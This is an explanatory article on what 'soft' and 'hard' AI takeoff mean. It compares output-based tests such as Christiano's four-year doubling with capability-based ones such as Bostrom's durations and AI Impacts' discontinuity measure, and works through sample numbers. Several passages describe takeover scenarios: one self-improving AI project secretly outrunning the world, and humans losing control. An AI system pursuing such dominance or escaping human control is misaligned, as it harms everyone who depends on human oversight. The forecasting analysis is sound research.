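# What "soft takeoff" means in AI forecasting: growth in world output or gradual gains in capability

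## What "takeoff" is and where "soft" and "hard" came from

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, together with the effects of that transition on the world. A soft (or slow) takeoff is gradual, and a hard (or fast) takeoff is abrupt. Forecasters disagree about what has to change gradually for a takeoff to count as soft. Some look at what AI systems can do, while others look at world output, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year (also called gross world product or world GDP).

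Suppose AI reaches human level in 2030 and then improves for eight years, at about the pace expected from past progress, until it is far above human level. Meanwhile, regulation, slow construction and cautious customers keep it out of most of the economy. World output keeps growing at about 3% a year, so by 2038 it is only 27% larger than in 2030. Then these obstacles disappear and output doubles in one year.

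A forecaster who judges by capability will call this takeoff soft, because the climb took eight years without a jump. Another who judges by output will call it hard under the test of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a takeoff is slow only if output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. The two forecasters agree about every event in the story but would give different probabilities for a soft takeoff.

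Takeoff speed is also separate from timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* gives the advent of human-level AI as the typical subject of a timeline. One person can expect human-level AI in 2030 followed by a twenty-year takeoff, while another expects it in 2070 followed by a one-week takeoff. The two forecasts do constrain each other a little. If two people agree that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in almost every field) will arrive in 2050, the one who expects the longer takeoff must also expect human-level AI sooner.

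### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

The phrase "hard takeoff" spread mainly through an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects those posts. The phrase had appeared earlier in the glossary of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which defines it only by duration, as a mind going from human-equivalent intelligence or below to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". When Hanson pressed him in 2008, Yudkowsky said he was hardly the inventor of the concept, and credited the statistician I. J. Good with the underlying idea of an "intelligence explosion".

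The mechanism being debated was recursive self-improvement. Once an AI is better at designing AI than the people who built it, it can redesign itself, and the new version is an even better designer. Salamon (2011) writes that the AI then "improves the thing that does the improving". The debaters called the very rapid rise in ability that might follow "foom".

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

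Hanson began his argument with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. His approximate real example was the team led in the 1960s by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, which built computer tools partly in order to build better tools. Although the team had the right ideas years before anyone else, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds would be an exception.

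Hanson also listed conditions that narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest, such as leaked information and shared standards, and conditions that widen it, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added several more, but complained that Hanson should have called the post "Local vs. Global Takeoff", a title that would also fit much of the debate.

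Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would be local because each improvement would stay in the system that made it, and its gains would compound there. AI programs of the time had such different designs that they could hardly share learned knowledge, let alone changes to their own code, and human brains could not adopt such changes at all. He called the alternative a "collective FOOM", in which many specialized AIs trade knowledge and skills and the whole economy accelerates together. He took this to be Hanson's view, but warned that he might be misstating it.

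Little of this depended on speed. Near the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a *local* foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. So a two-year transition could be hard in the sense that mattered to him, although it is far longer than the "days or hours" in his own glossary.

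Yudkowsky also argued about speed in his post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), where he compared self-improvement with reinvesting the returns on a bond. If y is ability, t is time and m is a constant, an outside designer working at a constant rate produces steady growth, y = m·t. A system whose rate of improvement depends on its own ability follows dy/dt = m·y, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(m·t). He expected a chain of such feedbacks either to stall or to accelerate rapidly. He thought improvement would stay within the narrow range of speeds that people would experience as gradual, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole", only if it followed exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

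One commenter correctly objected that m can take any value, so the equation contains no keyhole and no line between fast and slow. But Yudkowsky based his claim on a qualitative judgement about many feedbacks acting at once, and he said he did not believe any mathematics could predict the trajectory quantitatively. Hanson also doubted that judgement. He wrote that dozens of factors usually speed one another up, and the total still grows exponentially as usual, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

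### "Soft" as the denial of "hard"

This history left soft takeoff without a clear definition of its own. Yudkowsky, in his keyhole argument, treats it as a matter of pace. But if hard takeoff means that one project outruns the rest of the world, soft takeoff would most plainly mean that no project does. Issawiki's reference page *Continuous takeoff* lists "soft" among the names for a family of views that reject Yudkowsky's scenario and differ on the details.

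Defining soft takeoff as the absence of a hard takeoff is ambiguous because hard takeoff combined three features. It was quick, it happened inside one project, and it came with little warning. A future that lacks any one of these doesn't fit the description, so people can deny a hard takeoff while expecting quite different things. Readers also emphasized different features. A commenter on the 2008 post took hard takeoff to mean "foom without warning" and thought that years of visible progress beforehand would rule it out. *AI takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion continued, defines hard takeoff by its duration (minutes, days or months) and also requires the increase in capability to be local. The older LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* defines soft takeoff as self-improvement over years or decades, without specifying how many projects take part.

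Hanson's view doesn't fit on a single scale from soft to hard. He saw history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From that pattern he projected that the next transition would take a few years at most and that output would then double every week to every month, though he gave the pattern a quarter to a half chance of not continuing. If output doubles every month, it grows 4,096-fold in a year. So the best-known opponent of a hard takeoff, in the one-project sense, expected an economic acceleration far beyond anything on record. His future might even count as fast on Christiano's test, because a transition of a few years may be too short to include a four-year doubling.

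### Barnett's catalogue

In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, complained that people would argue for a slow or a fast takeoff and then, when he asked them to restate the term as something observable, describe something quite different from what he had understood. He collected about a dozen usages. He lists Hanson's as "Hansonian 'slow' takeoff" and warns that it is inaccurate to say Hanson expected AI capabilities to grow slowly.

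The entries differ in three choices that anyone defining a soft takeoff has to make, openly or not: which quantity to track, where the interval starts and ends, and what counts as gradual. The table compares five of the usages on these choices, including those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted takeoffs by how long they last, and Tobias Baumann, who proposed tracking the share of the world's economic activity attributable to autonomous AI systems.

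| Usage | Quantity tracked | Interval | Gradual if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-project meaning (2008 debate) | One project's power compared with everyone else's | From the onset of strong self-improvement to dominance | No project outruns the rest of the world |
| Bostrom | AI capability | From roughly human level to strong superintelligence | The passage takes decades or centuries |
| Barnett's "continuous takeoff" | AI capability | The development of powerful AI, with no fixed end points | Progress stays roughly on its past trend |
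| Christiano | World output | The years before output first doubles in one year | A four-year doubling finishes first |
| Baumann | Autonomous AI's share of economic activity | No threshold needed | The share rises slowly |

The choice of interval matters because one that begins at "human-level" AI may have no agreed start date if, as Baumann expected, AI surpasses people in some fields and not in others. His own measure avoids this problem but is hard to compute. A reader of Barnett's catalogue pointed out that if AI becomes a cheap commodity, AI companies will not make much profit from it, so their earnings would be a poor guide to how much of the economy AI runs.

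The speed of a takeoff also depends on how time is measured. Baumann allowed for "economic time", which adjusts for the rate of growth. Suppose a takeoff lasts one calendar year, during which output doubles every month. Those twelve doublings would take about 280 years at 3% growth, so the takeoff is abrupt in calendar time but very long in economic time. People live by the calendar, which is a strong reason to prefer calendar time if the worry is whether governments can react fast enough.

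### Growth rates and doubling times

Definitions based on output use doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Economic statistics usually give yearly percentages instead. If output grows by a fraction g each year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. For 3% growth, this is 0.693 ÷ 0.0296, or a little over 23 years.

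| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 1.3 |
| 9% | 8 years | 2.4 |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 |
| 41% | 2 years | 31 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The percentages are averages. Output that grows by 5%, 10%, 25% and then 40% doubles over four years, just as it would at a steady 19% a year. A four-year doubling can therefore begin with a year that looks almost ordinary.

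Barnett also included a "no takeoff" position, the belief that AI will never push output growth to a very high level. He tentatively set that level at more than 30% in a year. At 30%, output doubles in about 2.6 years. He added that this position is compatible with humanity building superintelligent computers.

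## Soft takeoff as a pattern of growth in world output

Paul Christiano set out his test in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) to state precisely what he expected and many others in AI safety denied. He wrote that a slow takeoff will include "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles", and that this will come before output first doubles within a single year. He added that an eight-year doubling will likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that a fast takeoff is the negation of this statement.

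### What the wording requires

The word "complete" matters because output can grow fast enough to double in four years without keeping up that pace for all four. Suppose output grows by 3% a year for decades, then by 19% in each of two years, and then doubles in the next year. Growth of 19% a year would double output in four years, but here it lasts only two. Output grows by just 50% over the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast.

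Because the definition refers to the first one-year doubling of output, later growth cannot change the classification. If output doubles in a year without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff was fast, even if growth then settles at 19% a year and output doubles every four years from then on.

Takeoff is slow if a four-year doubling of world output ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If Y(t) is world output at time t, the first one-year doubling starts at the earliest time T for which Y(T+1) ≥ 2·Y(T). Takeoff is then slow if Y(s+4) ≥ 2·Y(s) for some time s with s+4 ≤ T.

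If the four-year interval only had to begin first, almost every one-year doubling would satisfy the definition. The four years ending when the one-year doubling ends contain all of it, so output at least doubles over them too, unless it fell during the first three. Requiring the four-year interval to end slightly before the one-year doubling ends would hardly help. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year and switches overnight to doubling every year. Over the four years that end eleven months after the switch, output grows by a factor of about 2.07, so even this abrupt change would count as slow.

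Even on the correct reading, the four-year test can count an abrupt takeoff as slow. Suppose output grows by 3% in each of three years, by 83% in the fourth, and doubles in the fifth. Output just about doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow, although growth jumped from 3% to 83% within a year. Under the companion claim it does not count as slow, because output doubles over the fourth and fifth years together and, if it had been growing at 3% until then, no eight-year doubling came first.

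The companion claim can't replace the four-year test. If world output grew 10% a year for ten years and then suddenly doubled in one year, it would satisfy the companion claim, since output doubles in about seven years at 10% growth, but it would fail the four-year test. Christiano evidently meant the claims to hold together, as a description of growth that speeds up in stages, but forecasters usually quote only the four-year test.

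### Two invented economies

The table shows two imaginary economies that both grew by 3% a year for decades before year 0. In year 8, both grow by 110%.

| Year | Growth, economy A | Output, economy A | Growth, economy B | Output, economy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 100 | 3% | 100 |
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 8% | 113 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 12% | 127 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 18% | 150 | 4% | 114 |
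| 5 | 26% | 189 | 5% | 119 |
| 6 | 38% | 261 | 8% | 129 |
| 7 | 60% | 417 | 15% | 148 |
| 8 | 110% | 876 | 110% | 311 |

Economy A has a slow takeoff because its output more than doubles between year 2 and year 6, before the first one-year doubling begins in year 7. It also narrowly satisfies the companion claim, because output has slightly more than doubled over eight years by the time the first two-year doubling begins in year 5.

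Economy B has a fast takeoff because its output grows by only 36% in its best four-year stretch before the one-year doubling, from year 3 to year 7. If the two intervals could overlap, economy B would also pass, because its output rises from 114 in year 4 to 311 in year 8.

People in economy B get some warning, because growth in year 7 is 15%, five times the rate they were used to. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense can therefore include a middle phase between 3% and 100% growth, as long as that phase is too short or too weak to double output.

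Economy A is also the richer of the two throughout the transition. By year 7 it produces 2.8 times as much as economy B. Christiano made a point of this in his essay: slow takeoff, in his sense, means that AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. (Yudkowsky objected that "sooner" is true only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, which the two sides have no reason to agree on.)

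A takeoff can be slow even if AI's output triples every year, according to a simple model in a reply posted under *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. The model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so world output is the sum of what people and AI produce. If people produce 1 unit, world output first doubles within a year when AI's output goes from 1 to 3, which raises the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced only 1/81 of a unit and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore almost doubles over those four years, and a little growth in what people produce makes it a full doubling, so the takeoff is slow.

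If AI output grew tenfold each year, the one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Until then, world output would have risen by little more than ordinary growth, so the takeoff would be fast. So the boundary between slow and fast takeoff in this model is AI output growing roughly threefold a year. Few people would call an industry that tripled every year slow, and the label makes sense only by comparison with even faster growth.

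### When output never doubles in a year

Christiano's test depends on what comes before a one-year doubling of world output, which is a problem if no such doubling ever happens. If world output grows by 3% a year forever, it never doubles within four years, let alone one, so the statement that a four-year doubling will precede a one-year doubling is false. Anyone who defines fast takeoff as the negation of that statement has to call this steady growth a fast takeoff.

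This third case is the "no takeoff" of Barnett's catalogue, although he describes it in two different ways. In his discussion of Christiano, it means that output never doubles within a year, but in his own entry he tentatively sets a much lower ceiling of 30% annual growth. If growth peaks at 60%, the future is a "no takeoff" by the first description but not by the second.

A future in which growth climbs to 25% a year and stays there is harder to classify. Output then doubles about every three years and grows more than ninefold in a decade, but it never doubles in one year. The takeoff is slow if a four-year doubling can come "before" a one-year doubling that never happens, and fast if it can't. Both readings of "before" are defensible. It would not count as a takeoff at all under Barnett's discussion of Christiano.

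The simplest fix is to ask whether world output will ever double within one year and, if so, whether a four-year doubling will finish first. Takeoff is fast if output does double within one year but no four-year doubling finishes first. Christiano took seriously some futures in which output might never double within one year, including one where a single power halts economic growth before output is doubling every four years.

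With this repair, a completed four-year doubling with no one-year doubling before it permanently rules out a fast takeoff. A one-year doubling with no completed four-year doubling before it establishes a fast takeoff. No observation can establish "no takeoff", because a one-year doubling could still come later.

Recoveries from disasters create a different problem. Suppose a war halves world output in one year and rebuilding restores it over the next four. The recovery is a complete four-year doubling, so any later one-year doubling would count as a slow takeoff, however abrupt it was. If the world instead recovered within a single year, the recovery would be the first one-year doubling and would count as a fast takeoff, even though it had nothing to do with new technology.

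*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, avoids this by defining growth as explosive in a year when world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. A rebound from a crash doesn't qualify, because it only brings output back to where it was. Christiano's test could likewise count a doubling only if output reaches at least twice its previous peak.

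### The case for judging a takeoff by output

The central argument of Christiano's essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated passage by passage, has two premises. The first is that before anybody has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both are true, superintelligence will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed radically. For example, Christiano thought that AI able to produce growth of 50% a year would probably arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI able to produce growth of 100%.

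Nearly everyone accepts that worse versions of AI will come before better ones, but people disagree about whether the worse versions will be worth much. A machine can share nearly all of its successor's design and still be of little use, like an aircraft that can't quite get off the ground. Christiano expected the worse versions to be valuable, and he thought that the history of technology mostly supported this view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

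He also argued that if someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform it, because the owner would earn enormous profits in the meantime. This is persuasive if half the money buys an AI with much of the usefulness, but that is close to what the argument was supposed to establish.

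Christiano answered several other objections by pointing to an intermediate stage. Some people expected very powerful AI to spread through the economy almost at once, whereas the AI of 2018 took a long time to deploy. He replied that AI of intermediate power would come in between and take an intermediate time to deploy. Others expected a sudden change once AI could improve itself. He replied that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that is great at it. Neither reply gives the length of the intermediate stage. Under the output definition, a takeoff is soft only if that stage lasts long enough for the economy to double, so a stage of a few weeks would be consistent with Christiano's replies but still produce a fast takeoff.

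He thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains are only about a third the size of human brains, but chimpanzees are far worse at making technology. If AI follows the same course, the slightly worse AI will resemble a chimpanzee and have almost no economic value. AI would then have very little effect on world output until something much more capable appeared.

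Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines. When a trait isn't under selection, a small change can improve it enormously, because the easy improvements are still available. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful from the start, so they will make the easy improvements as they find them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the debate between the two men, compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would have had one all along.

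This is a good reason not to rely much on the comparison with chimpanzees, but it isn't evidence that useful intermediate systems exist. Yudkowsky doubted that such systems would be useful enough, or that regulators would let them into the economy in time. He thought Christiano had treated smooth progress as the default without justifying it.

Someone who accepts Christiano's premises has a strong reason to watch output. He called it a good barometer for the other effects of powerful AI, including large military advantages. If weaker AI is already worth a great deal, its value should show up in world output, and people will know that something extraordinary is happening when output has doubled in four years. Governments already publish output figures, so forecasters can score predictions against them without having to decide whether a machine is as intelligent as a person, which people can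 argue over indefinitely.

Christiano pressed this advantage in the later debate. Yudkowsky doubted that smooth trends in familiar measures would be very informative about the abilities that mattered. Christiano told him that Yudkowsky was free to propose something other than dollars or measurable benchmarks, but that he would be sceptical if Yudkowsky couldn't propose anything. That is a fair demand of a rival forecaster, although a quantity that is easy to measure isn't necessarily the right one.

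Christiano's one-sentence test also leaves open whose figures count, whereas *Explosive growth from AI automation* specifies that it means output as the relevant statistical agencies measure it. Nor does the test specify whether anything counts as output after people have lost control of it. Yudkowsky, for instance, was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days would count as the one-year doubling.

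The definition therefore suits Christiano's picture of the future better than his opponents'. Output will track the transition well if weaker AI is valuable and people use it. Output will reflect the transition too late to be of much use if weaker AI isn't valuable or goes unused, or if people lose the ability to influence events while growth is still normal, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later argued they might.

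### Whether output has ever taken off faster

Christiano once said he had set his threshold roughly so that it would break any plausible historical precedent. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether it does. World output has never come close to doubling in one year, so the researchers generalized the test to any length of time. They asked whether each n-year doubling of output began only after output had completed a doubling in 4n years or less.

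The study, for which Kokotajlo was the corresponding author, used Wikipedia's estimates of world output. Most of these come from a dataset compiled by the economist J. Bradford DeLong in 1998, which goes back to one million BC. For each date, the researchers calculated how long output had taken to double, then looked for an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long.

They found two apparent exceptions:

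| Period | Time output took to double | Precursor the test requires | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 to 3000 BC | 1,000 years | A doubling within 4,000 years | None that fast |
| 10,000 to 4000 BC | 6,000 years | A doubling within 24,000 years | Probably none, but records are sparse |

The researchers had to estimate the pace of growth before the 6,000-year doubling. Toward the end of the preceding period, output grew by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years. A doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that rate, and longer if growth had been speeding up. This is well over the test's limit of 24,000 years. Agriculture began around 9000 BC, near the start of the 6,000-year doubling.

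The period after 1300 AD was nearly another exception. Output doubled in 300 years, having not doubled over the 1,200 years immediately before. The period was not counted as an exception because output had doubled earlier, within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 AD. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery, which AI Impacts regarded as perhaps a different kind of case.

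The list contains nothing later than 3000 BC. Even the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this test, because each shorter doubling had a longer one before it. A change in growth must be more abrupt than that to count as fast under Christiano's definition.

When a participant in a later discussion pointed Christiano to these results, he conceded that his remark about precedent had been wrong. He then described his threshold as faster than historical precedent in absolute terms, but probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. He remained somewhat sceptical of the numbers and suspected that later revisions would show smaller accelerations, though he thought a fourfold change in doubling time still wouldn't look very strange.

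His scepticism about the numbers seems justified. For early history, the dataset seems to combine various estimates of human population with the assumption that output per person hardly changed. The two exceptions are therefore mostly findings about population growth, drawn from a record with gaps of thousands of years. They are also next to each other in time and may both reflect a single transition, the spread of farming. If the estimates are roughly right, even one transition undermines the claim that a fast takeoff would have no precedent, but one transition known from such poor data is not enough to estimate how likely another is.

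### Baumann's measure: how much of the economy AI runs

Christiano's definition doesn't mention AI. If cheap fusion power doubled world output in four years, that doubling would count under the definition as the precursor of a slow takeoff. Baumann, in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, also measures takeoff by the economy, but he tracks the fraction of economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems. He suggests measuring how long this fraction takes to go from, say, 10% to 90%. The takeoff is soft if this takes a long time and hard if it happens quickly, although he sets no dividing line.

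He distrusted "human-level AI" as a starting point because he expected AI's abilities to stay uneven. He argued that by the time AI matches people at its weakest intellectual task, it will vastly surpass them at most others, so "human-level AI" would mark the end of the transition. The economic share can rise from 10% to 90% whether AI is one powerful system or many modest ones.

The same figures show whether the transition is speeding up, as it would be if the share took ten years to go from 10% to 50% and only two to go from 50% to 90%. Baumann would leave out ordinary software and automation and count only systems that make decisions autonomously in some relevant sense. He admitted that it may be hard to separate the contributions of people and machines that work closely together, but thought that people could do it reasonably well by intuition. Statistical agencies would need a firmer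 method, so Baumann's measure loses much of the appeal of total output, which is public and checkable.

In the simple model where people and AI are interchangeable, the two definitions agree fairly well. If AI's output triples every year while human output stays the same, AI's share rises from 10% to 90% in exactly four years. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, the same rise takes just under two years. Christiano's test switches from slow to fast at about the growth rate that makes Baumann's transition last four years.

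The definitions give different results when AI replaces human work without adding much to total output. Suppose that over thirty years AI systems take over 90% of economic activity, at about the same cost as the people they replace, and world output keeps growing by 3% a year. This is a soft takeoff, or at least a long one, on Baumann's measure. On Christiano's test it is no takeoff, or a fast one if the forecaster applies the negation literally. Now suppose that after those thirty years the AI systems find a way to double output in a single year. That is a fast takeoff on Christiano's test, but on Baumann's measure the transition was gradual and is already over.

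Baumann also expected that whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow would depend on how time is measured. He thought it plausible that a takeoff would be fast in calendar time but much slower in economic time or in "political time", which is measured by changes in the relative power of people, institutions and values. In the model where AI's output triples each year, total output grows ninefold during the four-year transition. At the present growth rate, which Baumann assumed doubles output about every 20 years, that much growth would take more than 60 years.

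His measure shares a weakness with Christiano's, because both depend on people actually using AI. Baumann noted that AI might be able to do many jobs but, for some reason, not be given them. In that case, he suggested, one could ask what fraction of economic activity AI could take over if people deployed it. The answer depends on what AI can do, which can't be determined from total output or AI's present share of it.

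## Soft takeoff as a long or smooth rise in AI capability

Forecasters can also judge a takeoff by what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them. "Gradual" then has two meanings that people often confuse. Under the duration definition, takeoff is slow if the time between two stated levels of AI capability is long. Under the smoothness definition, takeoff is soft if capability roughly follows the trend of past progress, without a large jump. A takeoff can meet one definition but not the other, since a thirty-year rise can include a large jump and a smooth rise can take only months.

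### How long the climb takes

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the duration definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains, he measures the time from roughly human level to strong superintelligence, "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

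Bostrom predicted that a slow takeoff would give governments and other institutions time to react, and would let developers test more powerful systems step by step. But his categories are too broad to settle many disagreements. Takeoffs of two months and nine years both count as moderate, although a government would have far more time to react in the second. His "slow" is also much slower than Christiano's. A five-year rise from human level to superintelligence can count as slow on Christiano's test, but Bostrom would call it moderate.

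Some critics object to measuring takeoff in calendar time at all. They would compare its length with the amount of work needed to make the systems safe. By that standard, a two-year takeoff is long if the work takes six months and short if it takes ten years. This standard is harder to apply than calendar time because nobody knows how much work is needed.

### Whether the climb has jumps

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts proposed a way to measure jumps in progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.) She defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead people to expect. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the past rate. In 2007, for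 example, the best chess programs gained a bit over five years of progress at once.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates the size of a discontinuity in years by dividing the gain by the past yearly rate of progress, then subtracting the years since the last measurement. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of past progress. It took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100.

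Because the result is in years, it can be compared across things as different as chess ratings and bridge lengths. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once by some measure, and 53 more that were smaller or less certain. The researchers searched specifically for suspected jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole than in their collection. They concluded that large discontinuities were very rare. They said they had seen no convincing argument for expecting one in AI, but they considered the question open.

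In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), Barnett drew on Grace's measure to define "continuous takeoff" as a scenario in which powerful AI develops roughly as people would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. The table uses invented histories to show how this differs from a long takeoff. In each, a score of 100 on some measure of AI capability stands for human level and 200 for superintelligence.

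| Path of the score | Time from 100 to 200 | Largest discontinuity | Bostrom's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rises by 2 points every year | 50 years | None | Slow |
| It rises by 2 points a year, but one new system adds 40 points overnight | 30 years | 20 years | Slow |
| It doubles every six months, as it has for years | 6 months | None | Moderate |
| It rises by 2 points a year to 100, then one new system reaches 200 overnight | One night | 50 years | Fast |

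The thirty-year history is slow by Bostrom's measure of elapsed time, but it isn't continuous, because one system gains twenty years of progress overnight. The six-month history is continuous because the score keeps following its past trend. Even so, the AI has only a quarter of the human score a year before it reaches human level, and it is superintelligent six months after reaching it, so the change would seem very sudden to anyone who had ignored the trend.

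Barnett's example of fast but continuous progress was image generation. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, an early kind of image-making AI, could produce poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018, their faces were nearly photorealistic. Each paper improved slightly on the last and used more computing power, and no project got far ahead of the others.

He preferred the word "continuous" to "slow" or "soft" because he thought the length of a takeoff mattered less than whether a single project would break the trend and gain highly unusual capabilities. A continuous takeoff, as he meant it, could still leave power unevenly spread. Rifles, for example, improved gradually over many decades, but countries that could make them still had a large advantage over those that couldn't.

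Barnett treated staying on trend and having no runaway project as the same thing, but a new kind of chip that made every company's AI improve ten times as fast would break the trend without any company pulling ahead. This difference matters because Barnett cared about continuity mainly because of runaway projects, while Grace's measure detects a break in the trend whoever causes it.

### Why a smooth curve can still be steep

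The smoothness definition depends on how people extrapolate from the past. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the trend of the previous hundred years would have badly underestimated it. Whether the Industrial Revolution counts as continuous therefore depends on how far back the forecaster looks and what kind of curve they fit.

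The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, shows how much the choice of curve can matter. If ships had been growing linearly or exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the sizes of British warships, the best available record, fit a curve whose growth rate was rising, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. AI Impacts usually fits a straight line or an exponential curve, so it counts the ship as a very likely discontinuity.

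The same problem arises if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a capability score has risen by 10 points a year for a decade, then rises by 20, 40 and 80 points in the next three years. At the old rate, the gain of 80 points would have taken eight years, so getting it in one year is a discontinuity of seven years. That is below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, even though AI is now improving eight times as fast as before. The researchers would probably have adopted a faster trend by then, as they usually do after two surprising results in a row, which would make the discontinuity even smaller.

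AI Impacts acknowledges that a feedback loop of this kind could look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it, though it is not strictly one, because each step is only a little faster than the one before. The process that Yudkowsky expected to cause a hard takeoff could therefore count as smooth under a strict test for jumps. Under Barnett's test, it would count as smooth if people had expected progress to accelerate, but not if they had expected the old trend to continue.

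The calculation also misses some sudden changes that would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether there will be time to respond. If AI made no progress for twenty years and then made all the expected progress in a week, the calculation would give a discontinuity of zero, because the gain would equal the expected yearly rate multiplied by the years elapsed.

In mathematics, a curve is continuous if it has no breaks, however steep it is. Astral Codex Ten compares continuous but steep AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height even though the face is steep. For reasons like these, some of Barnett's readers preferred "gradual" or "incremental" to "continuous".

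### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast a takeoff that was both gradual and short. In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), he estimated that about three years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them.

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a brain does or that someone could do remotely. For example, part of a plumber's work is deciding what is wrong with a pipe, which AI could do without a body. Davidson weighted each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. If 2% of all pay for cognitive work went to writing emails, that task would count for 2%.

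AI can "readily" perform a task, in his sense, if organizations could profitably use it for that task after less than a year of adjustment. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace everyone doing it. The measure therefore includes tasks that AI could do even if companies don't let it.

The model's main input is effective compute, the computation used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson's best guess, in his summary *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, is that training an AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do 20% of them. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, closing that gap would take four years. In the model, AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, so effective compute grows faster and the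 gap closes sooner.

This estimate is quite uncertain because the size of the gap is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's detailed review of the report says Davidson allowed for a gap anywhere from tenfold to a billionfold, and calls his reasons hand-wavy. At tenfold growth a year, that range would allow a takeoff of one to nine years, before counting any speed-up.

Davidson then expected superintelligence 1 to 12 months after AGI, mainly because AGI would speed up research on software more than tenfold. In a rough calculation, he started from about 20,000 good researchers doubling the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. He assumed that each doubling would be 100 times harder by the time AGI arrived, so it would take 4 million researcher-years. But the computers that had trained the AGI could run about 100 million copies of it as researchers,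 using only a tenth of their power. If the copies could divide the work perfectly, they would finish the doubling in about two weeks, though Davidson allowed about a month.

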